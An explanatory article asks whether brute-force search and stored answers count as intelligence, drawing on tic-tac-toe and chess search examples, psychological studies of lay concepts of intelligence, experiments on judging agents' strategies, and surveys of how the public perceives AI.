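# Does brute-force problem solving count as intelligence? Everyday and research concepts compared

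## What is brute-force problem solving?

Brute-force problem solving means trying possibilities one after another until one works, without knowing beforehand which are promising. Someone who has forgotten the code to a four-digit padlock and turns the dials from 0000 towards 9999 is using brute force. Computers suit this method because they can test possibilities quickly and without tiring. But many people who admire a machine for winning a game or cracking a puzzle think less of it once they learn that it simply went through everything. Philosophers, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether that reaction is justified, partly because "brute force" and "intelligent" are each used in more than one way.

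In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's dictionary of algorithms, Bockholt (2009) defines *exhaustive search* as a method that "finds a solution by trying every possibility". Black (2008) defines *brute force* more loosely, as an algorithm that solves a problem inefficiently, often by trying every one of a wide range of solutions. For judging intelligence, it also matters what the searcher knows. In brute-force search, strictly speaking, a machine generates candidate answers and tests each one without information about which are likelier to succeed. In selective search, the machine uses such information to skip or postpone most of the candidates. A padlock owner who tries family birthdays first is searching selectively. Her hunch that people choose dates they can remember is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides a search and usually helps but may fail.

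A lookup table stores a ready-made output for every possible input, like a locksmith's register that lists each padlock's code beside its serial number. This removes the need to search for a solution when an input is given.

Brute-force search becomes impractical as problems get longer. A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 possible codes, one with eight has a hundred million and one with twelve has a trillion, because each new dial multiplies the total by ten. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Cryptographers rely on it, since every bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. According to *Brute force attacks*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, US guidance now sets a minimum of 128 bits, and trying every key of that length would take more energy than any conceivable machine could supply.

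### A game that a computer can exhaust, and one that it cannot

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to illustrate all of this. The first player has nine squares to choose from, the second has eight, and so on down to one, so there are at most 9! = 362,880 orders of filling the board. Many games end early because a player completes a row. In *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, the programmer Lomont (2024) had a computer play out every possibility and counted 255,168 different games. The first player wins 131,184 of them, the second wins 77,904, and 46,080 are draws.

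Mathematicians picture these games as a tree, with the empty board as the root, each legal move as a branch, and the finished games as the tips. In *How to Win at Tic-Tac-Toe*, a column for a mathematical society's gazette, Do calls working through the whole tree a "naive brute force approach" and doubts that anyone would want to do it by hand. Symmetry reduces the nine opening moves to three (corner, edge, centre), since the others are the same moves on a rotated board. Different games also pass through the same positions, and Lomont found only 5,478 distinct boards, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as one. A search that uses symmetry still seems to count as brute force, because symmetry only removes duplicates and doesn't show which of the remaining moves are good.

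Chess has a tree of the same kind, and in principle a machine could play perfectly by following every line to its end. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) estimates how long that would take. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one reply by Black give roughly 10^3 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which makes (10^3)^40 = 10^120 lines of play. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. His own figures give about 10^106 years, since 10^120 microseconds is 10^114 seconds and a year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds. A computer a billion times faster would still need about 10^97 years.

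### One move, found in three ways

Suppose a machine is playing X and it is X's turn on the board below. Each free square is marked with its number, counting from 1 at the top left to 9 at the bottom right.

```
 X | O | O
---+---+---
 4 | X | 6
---+---+---
 7 | X | O
```

A program that tries every line has only six to consider here.

| X plays | O replies | What follows | Result for X |
|---|---|---|---|
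| 4 | 6 | O has completed the right-hand column | loss |
| 4 | 7 | X takes 6 and completes the middle row | win |
| 6 | 4 | X takes 7 and the board is full | draw |
| 6 | 7 | X takes 4 and completes the middle row | win |
| 7 | 4 | X takes 6 and the board is full | draw |
| 7 | 6 | O has completed the right-hand column | loss |

The program then works backwards from the results. It scores a win for X as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. On O's turn, it assumes that O will pick the reply with the lowest score, so square 4 is worth −1, square 6 is worth 0 and square 7 is worth −1. On X's turn, it picks the square with the highest score, which is square 6. This procedure, called minimax, works the same way from the empty board, with a few hundred thousand lines instead of six.

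A second program might follow rules of thumb. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, used an ordered list of such rules in a noughts-and-crosses program in 1972. The program plays the first of these moves that is available: completing its own row, blocking the opponent's row, making a fork (two threats at once), preventing the opponent's fork, taking the centre, taking a corner, or taking an edge. On the board above, X has no row to complete, but O has two marks in the right-hand column with square 6 open. The program therefore blocks at 6 without considering what O might do next.

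These rules can mislead when applied individually. Corners are usually better than edges, but if X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre and O now takes a corner, X can take the last corner and make two threats, only one of which O can block. The list avoids this mistake because the rule against forks comes before the preference for corners. The whole list plays this game perfectly, which such rules can do only in small games. Shannon remarked that the maxims of chess, such as putting rooks on open files, have only a kind of statistical validity and that a counterexample to any of them can probably be found.

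The third program looks up the current board in a table, where the row for that board contains the number 6. A table covering every board needs at most 5,478 rows, but Lomont showed that a far smaller one is enough. If the program always makes the stored move, most positions never arise, so the table can omit them. He reduced the table to 96 entries, 22 for playing first and 74 for playing second, and a program using them never loses.

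All three machines put their X in square 6, but somebody who watched only their moves over many games might still be able to work out which machine was which. Lomont ran a test that bears on this, although for a different purpose. He played a program that used the full tree against the one with 96 entries, for 100,000 games with each of them going first, and every game ended in a draw. Neither program lost to an opponent that moved at random. But when moving second against that opponent, the tree program won about 78% of its games and the table program about 85%, so an observer could have told these two apart after enough games.

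That difference has little to do with whether a program searches for its moves or looks them up. Many positions offer several equally safe moves, and the two programs chose among them differently, which happened to give a careless opponent more chances to go wrong against one of them. Juul's *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe* describes a program that goes through every possible game before its first move and then picks at random among the best moves. Anyone could copy it into a table by listing all the best moves for each position and adding the same random pick. The copy would play exactly as the original does, though timing it or inspecting its memory might still reveal the table.

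### What people call brute force

Brute-force problem solving, in the dictionary sense, means trying every possibility. The phrase "brute-force search" is strictly correct only in this sense, but people use it more broadly.

People who talk about brute force sometimes have in mind a machine that stores every answer. Shannon considered this for chess, imagining a "dictionary" that lists every possible position with the correct move beside it. It would need about 10^43 entries, and he judged it as impractical as the full search. He did not call it brute force himself, but others understandably group it with search, since neither machine seems to do anything clever when its turn comes. A searching machine does its work after it receives the question, whereas somebody has to fill a lookup table in advance. Shannon mentioned filling it either by calculating every line or by asking a chess master,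 in which case the table would record a great deal of the master's good judgement. Philosophers have imagined a similar machine that conducts a whole conversation from stored answers.

People also use the phrase for machines that apply a very large amount of computation to a selective method. After describing exhaustive search to a fixed depth, Shannon proposed a better chess program that would drop pointless lines and follow forcing ones further. He still complained that it gave the impression of relying too much on "brute force" calculation and too little on logical analysis of the position. By the strict definition, that program does no brute-force search. The IEEE overview likewise discusses present-day password guessing under brute-force attacks, but explains that attackers rarely try every possible password. Like the padlock owner who tried birthdays, they start with likely guesses,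 though they make far more of them. They use lists of words, common ways of altering those words, and statistical models of what people choose.

Do's column describes a proof that combined selection with a large amount of computation. Qubic is noughts and crosses on a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, where the first three moves can be played in 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways. In 1980 Oren Patashnik proved by computer that the first player can always win. His program cut these possibilities to seven, partly by using the cube's symmetries, but still needed more than 1,500 hours of processor time. People may disagree about whether this is brute force, depending on whether they focus on the processor time or the reduction to seven possibilities.

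So a person who dismisses a machine as "just brute force" could mean several things, and each needs different evidence. If they mean that it tries every candidate, we need to check whether it skips any, and why. If they mean that it only stores answers, we need to examine its memory and find out who put the answers there. If they mean that it uses a lot of computation, we need to compare it with something else, such as a human player or a more efficient program.

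Programmers do not always mean "brute force" as an insult. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, says in its entry on the term that whether the approach is stupid depends on the context, because on a small problem the extra computing time may cost less than the hours a programmer would spend devising a more "intelligent" algorithm. The quotation marks around "intelligent" are in the original, but the entry still uses the word as the opposite of brute force, even though it is not discussing the nature of mind.

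### Two senses of "intelligent"

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". When people ask whether a machine is intelligent at all, they are usually asking about something like "the possession of thought or reason". When they call one person more intelligent than another, they assume both can think and are comparing how well they do it.

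A five-year-old who keeps losing at noughts and crosses certainly has thoughts. A program that never loses plays better than she does, but that doesn't settle whether it has thoughts. In ordinary talk, people easily move between whether something has intelligence and how much it has. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, does the same. It observes that some people might call worms or bacteria intelligent and more people would call dogs intelligent, which is about whether something has intelligence. It then suggests that an ant colony can act more intelligently than any of its ants, and a corporation more intelligently than a person, which is about how much.

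Poole and Mackworth write that "it is only the external behavior that defines intelligence", so an agent that acts intelligently is intelligent. This is a behavioural definition, on which only what a system does or could do matters. If the three noughts-and-crosses machines make the same moves in every possible game, anyone who holds such a definition must judge them equally intelligent. Block argues instead that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, yet one might be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because of how each arrives at its responses. His view calls for a process definition, on which it also matters how the behaviour comes about.

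Suppose a machine reliably solves hard problems by trying every possibility, looking up a stored answer, or using a lot of computation on a search that skips most of the candidates. Can it think at all? If so, is it any less intelligent than something that reaches the same answers with less work?

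## What do people mean when they call someone intelligent?

Most people use the word "intelligent" without having to define it. A lay concept, which psychologists also call an implicit theory, is what people without special training mean by a word. Psychologists study lay concepts of intelligence by asking people to describe intelligent behaviour and then checking how people judge particular individuals. In *The Concept of Intelligence*, Robert Sternberg (2000) argues that lay concepts deserve study whether or not they are correct, because people act on them. Job interviewers, for example, use their own ideas of intelligence when they decide whom to hire.

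### Resemblance to an ideal person

In 1979 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that people call somebody intelligent to the extent that she resembles their prototype of an ideally intelligent person. On this view, "intelligent person" has better and worse examples, just as people find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. It differs from a concept with strict conditions, such as "triangle", which requires three sides. Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, thought the surveys done up to then supported Neisser's view.

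If Neisser was right, no single ability is essential to intelligence. People judge someone who reasons well but speaks badly by their overall resemblance to the ideal intelligent person. A critic who says that brute force can't be intelligent because it lacks insight is treating insight as a strict requirement, like having three sides is for a triangle. In the everyday sense of the word, a lack of insight would count against calling brute force intelligent but wouldn't rule it out.

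To find out what the prototype contains, Sternberg, Barbara Conway, Jerry Ketron and Morty Bernstein ran a study, published in 1981. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), the technical report behind it, describes how they asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Experts and non-student laypeople then rated the behaviours, partly for how well each one fitted an ideally intelligent person.

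The team used factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, and found three groups in the laypeople's ratings. Practical problem-solving ability included reasoning logically, identifying connections among ideas and seeing all aspects of a problem. Verbal ability included speaking clearly and conversing well. Social competence included accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes and showing an interest in the world at large. The experts' ratings produced similar groups. Someone who solves hard problems but can't hold a conversation or admit a mistake therefore matches only part of the ideal.

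These groups may be less distinct than their labels suggest. *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* (Coane, Cipollini and colleagues, 2023) mentions later work in which people separated intelligent from unintelligent behaviour but did not distinguish strongly among the intelligent behaviours.

### Closer to wisdom than to creativity

A lack of creativity might explain people's low opinion of brute force, since a machine that tries everything never seems to have an idea of its own. This explanation works only if people closely associate intelligence with creativity. Sternberg tested that association in 1985, along with the one between intelligence and wisdom.

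He began by collecting behaviours typical of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. Seventeen residents of New Haven, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, listed 156 behaviours. Professors of art, business, philosophy and physics made lists for their own fields. In the first experiment, 30 other laypeople rated each of the 156 behaviours three times on a scale from 1 to 9, for how typical it is of an ideally intelligent person, a creative person and a wise person. Between 65 and 85 professors in each field did the same with their field's list.

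Sternberg then correlated the average ratings across behaviours. The correlation approaches 1 if the behaviours that score high for intelligence also score high for wisdom, and is near 0 if the two sets of ratings are unrelated.

| Who rated | Intelligence and wisdom | Intelligence and creativity | Creativity and wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Art professors | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
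| Business professors | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Philosophy professors | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Physics professors | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

Laypeople associate intelligence with creativity, but much more loosely than with wisdom. Their ratings of intelligence share about 56% of their variation with their ratings of wisdom but only 11% with their ratings of creativity, as measured by the squared correlation. This difference may affect what they expect of an intelligent machine's goals.

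Philosophers were the only group to rate creativity as closer to intelligence than wisdom is. They have also written much of the literature on whether brute force is intelligent, and their readers may not mean the same thing by the word. The evidence for this difference is weak, because each group rated a different list and most of the professors who received the questionnaire did not return it.

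In the second experiment, 40 Yale students sorted behaviours into piles according to which were likely to occur together in one person. For each of the three qualities, they worked with the 40 behaviours that laypeople had rated most typical, without knowing what the behaviours had in common. Sternberg turned the piles into a kind of map on which behaviours lie close together if students often put them in the same pile. For intelligence, three dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance. He gave each end of each dimension a name:

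- practical problem-solving ability, opposite verbal ability
- intellectual balance and integration, opposite goal orientation and attainment
- contextual intelligence (understanding one's surroundings and learning from experience), opposite fluid thought (quick thinking, mathematics and a high IQ).

The map for wisdom helps explain the high correlation. Six of the nine behaviours under practical problem solving also appear under reasoning ability, the leading heading for wisdom, though Sternberg counts five. They include having a logical mind and being able to apply knowledge to particular problems. People expect a wise person to reason as well as an intelligent person does, and also to consider advice, be fair and show concern for others.

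The low correlation of 0.33 compares intelligence with the whole character of a creative person, so inventive problem solving could well be closer to intelligence than that figure implies. The behaviours on the map for creativity include being impulsive, being emotional and building castles in the sky. People may regard these as signs of a creative temperament but not as especially intelligent, which would lower the correlation even if they thought that having new ideas was thoroughly intelligent. Judging by the students' piles, the ability to combine old information and theories in a new way is close to having a high IQ and far from being impulsive.

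The other two experiments tested whether these ideals relate to how people judge intelligence. In the third, 30 adults described themselves on the questionnaires, and Sternberg calculated how closely each description matched the laypeople's ideal. Resemblance to the intelligent ideal correlated at 0.48 with scores on a nonverbal intelligence test, though with so few people the true value could lie anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.72. A positive correlation also doesn't prove the lay concept right because, as Sternberg points out, psychologists base their theories, and hence their tests, partly on the same everyday ideas.

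In the fourth experiment, 40 adults read 54 invented letters of recommendation and rated the person in each. One letter says that Gerald has good problem-solving ability, can grasp complex situations, is capable of high achievement and attaches importance to well-presented ideas. Sternberg predicted each rating by averaging the scores that laypeople in the first experiment had given the behaviours in the letter. His predictions for intelligence correlated at 0.89 with the actual ratings. We would expect this if people add up points of resemblance, as Neisser proposed, without requiring any one of them. The readers hardly distinguished intelligence from wisdom in their ratings, which correlated at 0.94, compared with 0.69 for intelligence and creativity.

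### Flexibility, originality and autonomy

Someone who finds brute force unintelligent may think it lacks something more specific than creativity, such as flexibility, originality or autonomy. A machine that tries every possibility never changes its approach, comes up with nothing new and does only what its program specifies. If these three qualities are part of the lay concept of intelligence, they should appear among the behaviours that people consider most typical of it. Sternberg lists 38 of the 40 behaviours that the students sorted.

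The list for intelligence includes flexibility, in the ability to change directions and use another procedure (under practical problem solving) and in learning from past mistakes or successes (under contextual intelligence). Originality is almost absent, and the closest item is a "unique ability" to look at a problem and solve it. Being imaginative or unorthodox appears only in the list for creativity, while combining old information in a new way appears in the lists for creativity and wisdom.

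Autonomy is harder to judge because the word has several meanings. The lists describe the intelligent person as motivated by goals, able to see opportunities and aware of when to take them, all of which require some initiative. But they put making up one's own rules and refusing to conform under the creative person. The lists contain only the top 40 of 156 behaviours, so a missing behaviour may still count to some degree.

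According to Sternberg, physics professors associated creativity with finding shortcuts in problem solving and going beyond standard methods. Selective search, unlike brute force, relies on such shortcuts. For intelligence, the professors emphasised precise mathematical thinking and a quick grasp of the laws of nature. They may have counted finding shortcuts as a mark of intelligence too, since their ratings for creativity and intelligence correlated at 0.64.

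### Knowledge and memory

In 2020, Coane and colleagues asked 402 Americans, aged 18 to 32 and recruited online, to write down what "being intelligent" meant to them. They asked the same about "knowing" and "remembering", in random order. Two researchers read every answer and noted which themes it mentioned.

Knowledge was the most common theme, appearing in 49% of the definitions of being intelligent. Several kinds or components of intelligence appeared in about 30%, and mastery, meaning deep understanding or expertise, appeared in 29%. Creativity appeared in only 6%. Although participants often mentioned knowledge when they defined being intelligent, just 1% mentioned intelligence when they explained what knowing is. Coane and colleagues sum up the lay view as "Knowledge Plus", meaning that an intelligent person has knowledge and also uses it to solve problems and learn more.

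This seems to count against the view that stored answers have no place in the ordinary concept of intelligence. A large stock of information was already part of the ideal in 1985, when it appeared among the behaviours under verbal ability. But participants often wrote about applying what one knows, and one defined being intelligent partly as "knowing many things without reference". That person would presumably give little credit for an answer copied from a book.

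Few definitions of being intelligent mentioned memory. Coane and colleagues report a share of 1%, compared with 16% for definitions of knowing. The 1% figure is doubtful because the significance test printed with it fits a gap of about seven percentage points, which would put the share nearer 9%. Either way, people who value knowledge seem to think less about storing it than about what a person understands and can do with it.

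People may leave a theme out of a short answer even if it matters to them, so the 6% for creativity doesn't measure how many consider it part of intelligence. Question order may also have affected the answers, because half of the participants would have seen the question about knowing first, which could have made them think of knowledge. Still, both this result and the 1985 ratings indicate that creativity is not the first thing people think of. Specialists may think of it more readily, since Coane and colleagues note that creativity was prominent in the experts' verbal factor in the 1981 study.

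### Memorising in other cultures

The studies so far drew on American participants, and people elsewhere may regard memorising more highly. In *Chinese and Australian Concepts of Intelligence*, Chen (1994) used ratings of relevance to compare Australian with Taiwanese students, and people who had attended traditional Chinese schools with those who had attended English ones. In their review *Human Abilities*, Sternberg and Kaufman (1998) report that Chen found three factors in the Chinese concept of intelligence: nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory.

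This factor shows only that Chinese participants rated the memory items alike, not that they regard rote memory as a large part of intelligence. They could have rated all of the items low. This is plausible because, in a study Chen and Chen published in 1988, Hong Kong graduates from both Chinese-language and English-language schools considered memory the least important of the skills they rated. Better evidence comes from a 1982 study by Chen and colleagues, also in Sternberg and Kaufman's review, in which Chinese students viewed memory for facts as important to intelligence, while Australian students viewed it as trivial.

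In *Taiwanese Chinese Peoples Conceptions of Intelligence*, Yang and Sternberg (1997) asked participants to describe an intelligent person, then had people rate the attributes they named. Five factors emerged: general cognitive ability, interpersonal intelligence, intrapersonal intelligence (understanding oneself), intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. Memory was not among them. Sternberg and Kaufman suggest that the two research projects may have produced different results because they studied different groups of Chinese people, used different methods or took place at different times. The method is a likely cause, since people can rate the relevance of memory when a researcher lists it, even if they would not have mentioned it themselves.

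Not every group excludes memorising from intelligence, but there is little evidence that any group considers it central. Someone who respects a good memory also doesn't necessarily respect a lookup table, because a student who knows a thousand facts has learned them, whereas someone else fills in the table.

Views of the other qualities vary too. In a 1980 study by Gill and Keats, which Sternberg and Kaufman also describe, Malay students valued practical skills, speed and creativity, while Australian students valued academic skills and the ability to adapt to new events. Chewa adults in Zambia emphasised cooperativeness and obedience, which is nearly the opposite of autonomy. Western schooling encourages pupils to go beyond the information given and to reach a solution in as few moves as possible, so people with that schooling have a particular reason to look down on a method that tries everything.

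Even within one American city, San Jose, Latino parents stressed social competence, while Asian and Anglo parents stressed cognitive skills. However, Sternberg (2019), in *Intelligence in Worldwide Perspective*, concludes that people around the world include both cognitive and social-emotional competence in their conceptions of intelligence.

### Ideal people and ways of solving problems

Most of these studies asked participants what an intelligent person is like. Fang and Keats (1987) asked Chinese and Australian adults and children this question and sorted the answers into general ability, thinking ability and personality. Asking about a person encourages answers about character and assumes that the person can think. In Block's terms, the surveys are therefore evidence about the comparative sense of "intelligent", but they provide little evidence about what would make people deny that something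 thinks at all.

They also can't show whether people value a trait in itself or treat it as a sign of something else. Someone who knows a great deal has usually read widely, understood much of it and remembered it. Participants who list knowledge may admire the knowledge itself, or they may be inferring the abilities that normally produce it. In people, knowledge and those abilities go together often enough that nobody has to choose between them.

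The same difficulty affects problem solving, because the 1985 list includes good problem-solving ability without specifying how the person solves the problems. Suppose one padlock owner finds her code by trying family birthdays and another finds his by counting up from 0000. Both have solved the problem. If the first owner runs out of birthdays and starts again from 0000, she shows the ability to change directions and use another procedure by turning to brute force. To learn how people would judge these two, a researcher would have to keep the answer the same, vary the method and ask who had been more intelligent.

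## When do people call a machine intelligent?

Psychologists have run an experiment similar to the padlock comparison, using mazes instead of locks. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome or Strategy?*, showed people short animations of a mouse looking for a treat and asked them to rate its intelligence from 1 to 5. The mouse knew the layout of the maze but not where the treat was, so an efficient mouse would start with rooms that were large or close by. In half of the mazes, the experimenters placed the treat so that an efficient mouse had to search exhaustively, while a lucky one could find it in fewer steps.

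In the first experiment, 12 people gave an efficient mouse an average of 4.7 if it found the treat early and 4.6 if it had to look everywhere. They gave only 3.9 to a mouse that took a less sensible route but happened to succeed quickly. A mouse that forgot where it had been and checked the same places again scored 3.0. The efficient mouse could choose a good order in which to look, so it isn't a pure case of brute force. But these viewers don't seem to have minded an exhaustive search when the mouse had no better option.

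The 30 people in the second experiment, recruited online, cared more about luck. They gave the efficient mouse 4.5 if it found the treat early but 4.1 if it had to look everywhere. Kryven and colleagues found that 19 of them judged the mouse's strategy and rated an efficient mouse the same whether or not it was lucky. The other 11 judged the result and rated an efficient mouse about 1.5 points higher when it was lucky.

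The same team describes three further experiments in *Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021). People used both the plan and the outcome as signs of intelligence, and they judged the plan even when they didn't see how the search ended. The weight each person gave to the two correlated with cognitive reflection, roughly the ability to question the first answer that comes to mind. The team suggests that people judge plans if they have enough context and mental resources, and otherwise fall back on outcomes. If so, someone who gives a brute-force machine little thought may call it intelligent simply because it succeeded.

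*Outcome or Strategy?* also gives an everyday example, in which a person who works out a puzzle unaided acts more intelligently than one who copies the printed solution. Most readers would probably agree, but the experiments did not test this judgment.

### Reading the program

Viewers of the mouse had to guess its method from its movements, but Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, showed people the method itself. They taught online participants, most of whom had never programmed, a simple language made of blocks such as "move forward", "turn left" and "if path to right". The participants then watched pairs of programs steer a robot in the same maze and chose the better program. In each pair, either both programs reached the goal or neither did, and they differed substantially in only one respect: one program took fewer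 steps, had shorter code, or could solve more of the other mazes a robot might meet.

The table gives the share of participants who chose that program. Random choice would produce 50%. In the second experiment, which used many more pairs, half of the participants had to pick which program solves more mazes, instead of which program is better.

| Advantage of one program | "Better", first experiment | "Better", second experiment | "Solves more mazes", second experiment |
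|---|---|---|---|
| Takes fewer steps | 96% | 88% | 60% |
| Has shorter code | 89% | 66% | 44% |
| Solves more mazes | 62% | 62% | 63% |

Both robots did equally well in the maze, so somebody who cared only about behaviour would have no reason to prefer shorter or more general code. Bigelow and Ullman conclude that people are "intuitive cognitivists", who also value how behaviour comes about. The preference for more general programs is modest, since 38% chose the other one. However, participants did hardly any better when explicitly told to pick the program that solves more mazes. Many probably found it hard to work out from the code what a program could do in other mazes, so the figure may understate how much they cared about generality.

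Exhaustive search does well on two of these measures, generality and simplicity, but badly on speed. The most general programs in the study follow a wall, and the simplest of them needs only a few blocks of code. If there is a path to the left, the robot turns left and moves forward. Otherwise it turns right. It then repeats the process. This program solves more than 90% of the sampled mazes by going systematically down every corridor, but it is very slow. Participants cared most about speed, so people who dislike brute force may be reacting to its slowness. The experimenters collected some answers about programs that were better in one respect and worse in another, but didn't analyse those answers because it is unclear how to weigh steps against blocks of code.

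Asking which program is "better" also doesn't directly measure judgments of intelligence, because people can prefer one program without thinking it more intelligent. In a follow-up with 300 people, Bigelow and Ullman asked about "agents" instead of "programs" and found no significant change in the preferences for shorter and more general code. This makes it less likely that participants were merely grading the code, but Bigelow and Ullman still didn't ask about intelligence. No experiment has turned up in which laypeople judge the intelligence of a plain brute-force search or a real table of memorised answers. Nor has one turned up that varies only a machine's creativity or only its autonomy and measures how intelligent people think it is.

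### What "AI" brings to mind

Surveys of what people think "AI" refers to don't measure what they think intelligence is, because "artificial intelligence" has become the name of a technology. A driver can call her satnav AI without believing that it is intelligent, just as she can call her phone a smartphone without believing that it is smart.

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots and science fiction, 7% images and videos, 6% generative AI or large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and 3% search engines. The answers also depend on the setting. In two national surveys reported in *Welcome to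 the Brave New World* (2025), workers associated AI in the workplace with efficiency and automation, while the general public linked it to various everyday technologies.

In 2020, before chatbots became popular, Fortuna and Gorbaniuk (2022), in *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, asked 173 IT professionals and 338 other people to rate from 1 to 7 how good an example of AI each of 50 things was. Participants saw the name and a photograph of each thing. The researchers ranked the examples by average rating.

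| Example | Rank among IT professionals | Rank among others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 1 | 1 |
| Neural network | 3 | 43 |
| Chess program | 9 | 6 |
| Go program | 13 | 21 |
| Humanoid robot | 25 | 10 |
| Product recommendation software | 35 | 50 |
| Car navigation | 41 | 27 |

Fortuna and Gorbaniuk interpret the ratings to mean that the professionals think of AI mainly as systems that run on algorithms, while other people think of it as systems that imitate living things. The rankings don't fit this division perfectly, since the professionals ranked the Terminator seventh and the others ranked it thirtieth. Both groups put the chess program in their top ten, so its heavy reliance on search didn't exclude it from the category. But a photograph doesn't show how a chess program works, and many participants may not have known.

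Metaphors show more directly what people think the machine is doing. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" and collected 11,790 valid answers (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Another 5% chose a library or encyclopedia, including one person who described a librarian who can recite information about every book on the shelves. So about one person in seven pictured AI as something that stores or finds answers, much like a lookup table.

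People who compared AI to a search engine or a library did not necessarily mean it as a criticism. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to score how competent each metaphor made AI sound, and both of these scored as competent. Over the period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, but 8% less competent. Seeing a machine as human-like is evidently different from seeing it as capable, although the scores reflect the wording of people's answers rather than their direct judgements. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) draws the same distinction between perceived intelligence (knowledge and cognitive ability) and anthropomorphism (attributing personal characteristics, motives or intentions to a thing). It cites studies of digital assistants in which people who saw an assistant as more intelligent also tended to anthropomorphise it more.

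Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts. In *Reflection of Its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) report that both groups used ideas about "humanness" to explain what AI is like. They define humanness as "the set of traits considered to distinguish humans from other intelligent actors", so a machine could be intelligent and still lack humanness. A person who insists that a computer doesn't really think may mean that it isn't intelligent, or only that it isn't like us. The experts expressed much the same views as the public in slightly different words. However, most of the researchers surveyed for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) did not accept that the word "intelligent" applies to current systems.

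People credit machines with some kind of mind. Psychologists often divide the perception of minds into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to sense and feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews studies in which people generally saw more agency than experience in AI systems. In one study, participants rated every machine, including a robot vacuum cleaner and two human-like robots, as having more agency than a human fetus but less than a frog. If people mean anything like this when they call such a machine intelligent, they are applying a fairly low standard.

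### The AI effect

People may also change their minds about a machine after it succeeds. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines the AI effect as the tendency to stop believing that a task requires intelligence once a machine succeeds at it. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of speech recognition. Many people considered it AI until phones and smart speakers did it well, and they may now regard it as an ordinary tool. He notes that people often begin such judgements with "That's not really AI, that's just…". The complaint that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was "just brute force" has the same form.

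Some defenders of AI think it is unfair to change the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it. Suppose a sceptic says that a machine will be intelligent when it plays chess like a master, but when a machine does so, she asks for poetry instead. If she changes her standard only because a machine has met it, no machine can ever satisfy her, and her opinion has little to do with what machines can do.

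The sceptic can reply that she still means the same thing by "intelligence" but has corrected a belief about what chess requires. Among people, playing well goes along with planning, concentration and an ability to learn, so she took it as a sign of a generally capable mind. She learned from the machine that a player can have the skill without the rest. *AI Evaluation* (2014) explains the AI effect in this way. Much research followed Marvin Minsky's definition of AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Engineers concentrated on those tasks and built machines that solved them without being intelligent.

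Melanie Mitchell made a related point in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report. She argued that computers could beat grandmasters at chess while young children still had more common sense than computers, which would be hard to explain if playing chess were a step on a continuous path to general intelligence. Her examples come from the machines of that time, but the argument holds as long as one machine excels at chess and can do little else.

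Alan Turing suggested another possibility in "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", the last section of a 1948 report. He wrote that "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict, or which seems to have little underlying plan. On this view, any method, even one as subtle as a chess master's, would stop seeming intelligent once we understood it well enough.

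An experiment could separate these explanations by telling people that a machine has mastered a task and varying what they hear about its method. One group would hear that it tried every possibility, another that it worked out general principles, and a third nothing about the method. If the AI effect comes from learning about the task, opinions of the machine should fall mainly in the first group, which should also expect it to fail at related problems. If people are just moving the standard, opinions should fall in all three groups. If Turing was right, they should fall in both groups that heard an explanation. The experimenter could also describe a person who used the same method, since anyone with a consistent standard would think less of that person's achievement too. Asking participants beforehand what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, and by what method, would help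 show whether they kept to their answers.

Existing studies cover only part of this. Bigelow and Ullman's participants took the program into account when the behaviour was equally good, as the sceptic's reply requires, but they never compared a machine with a person.

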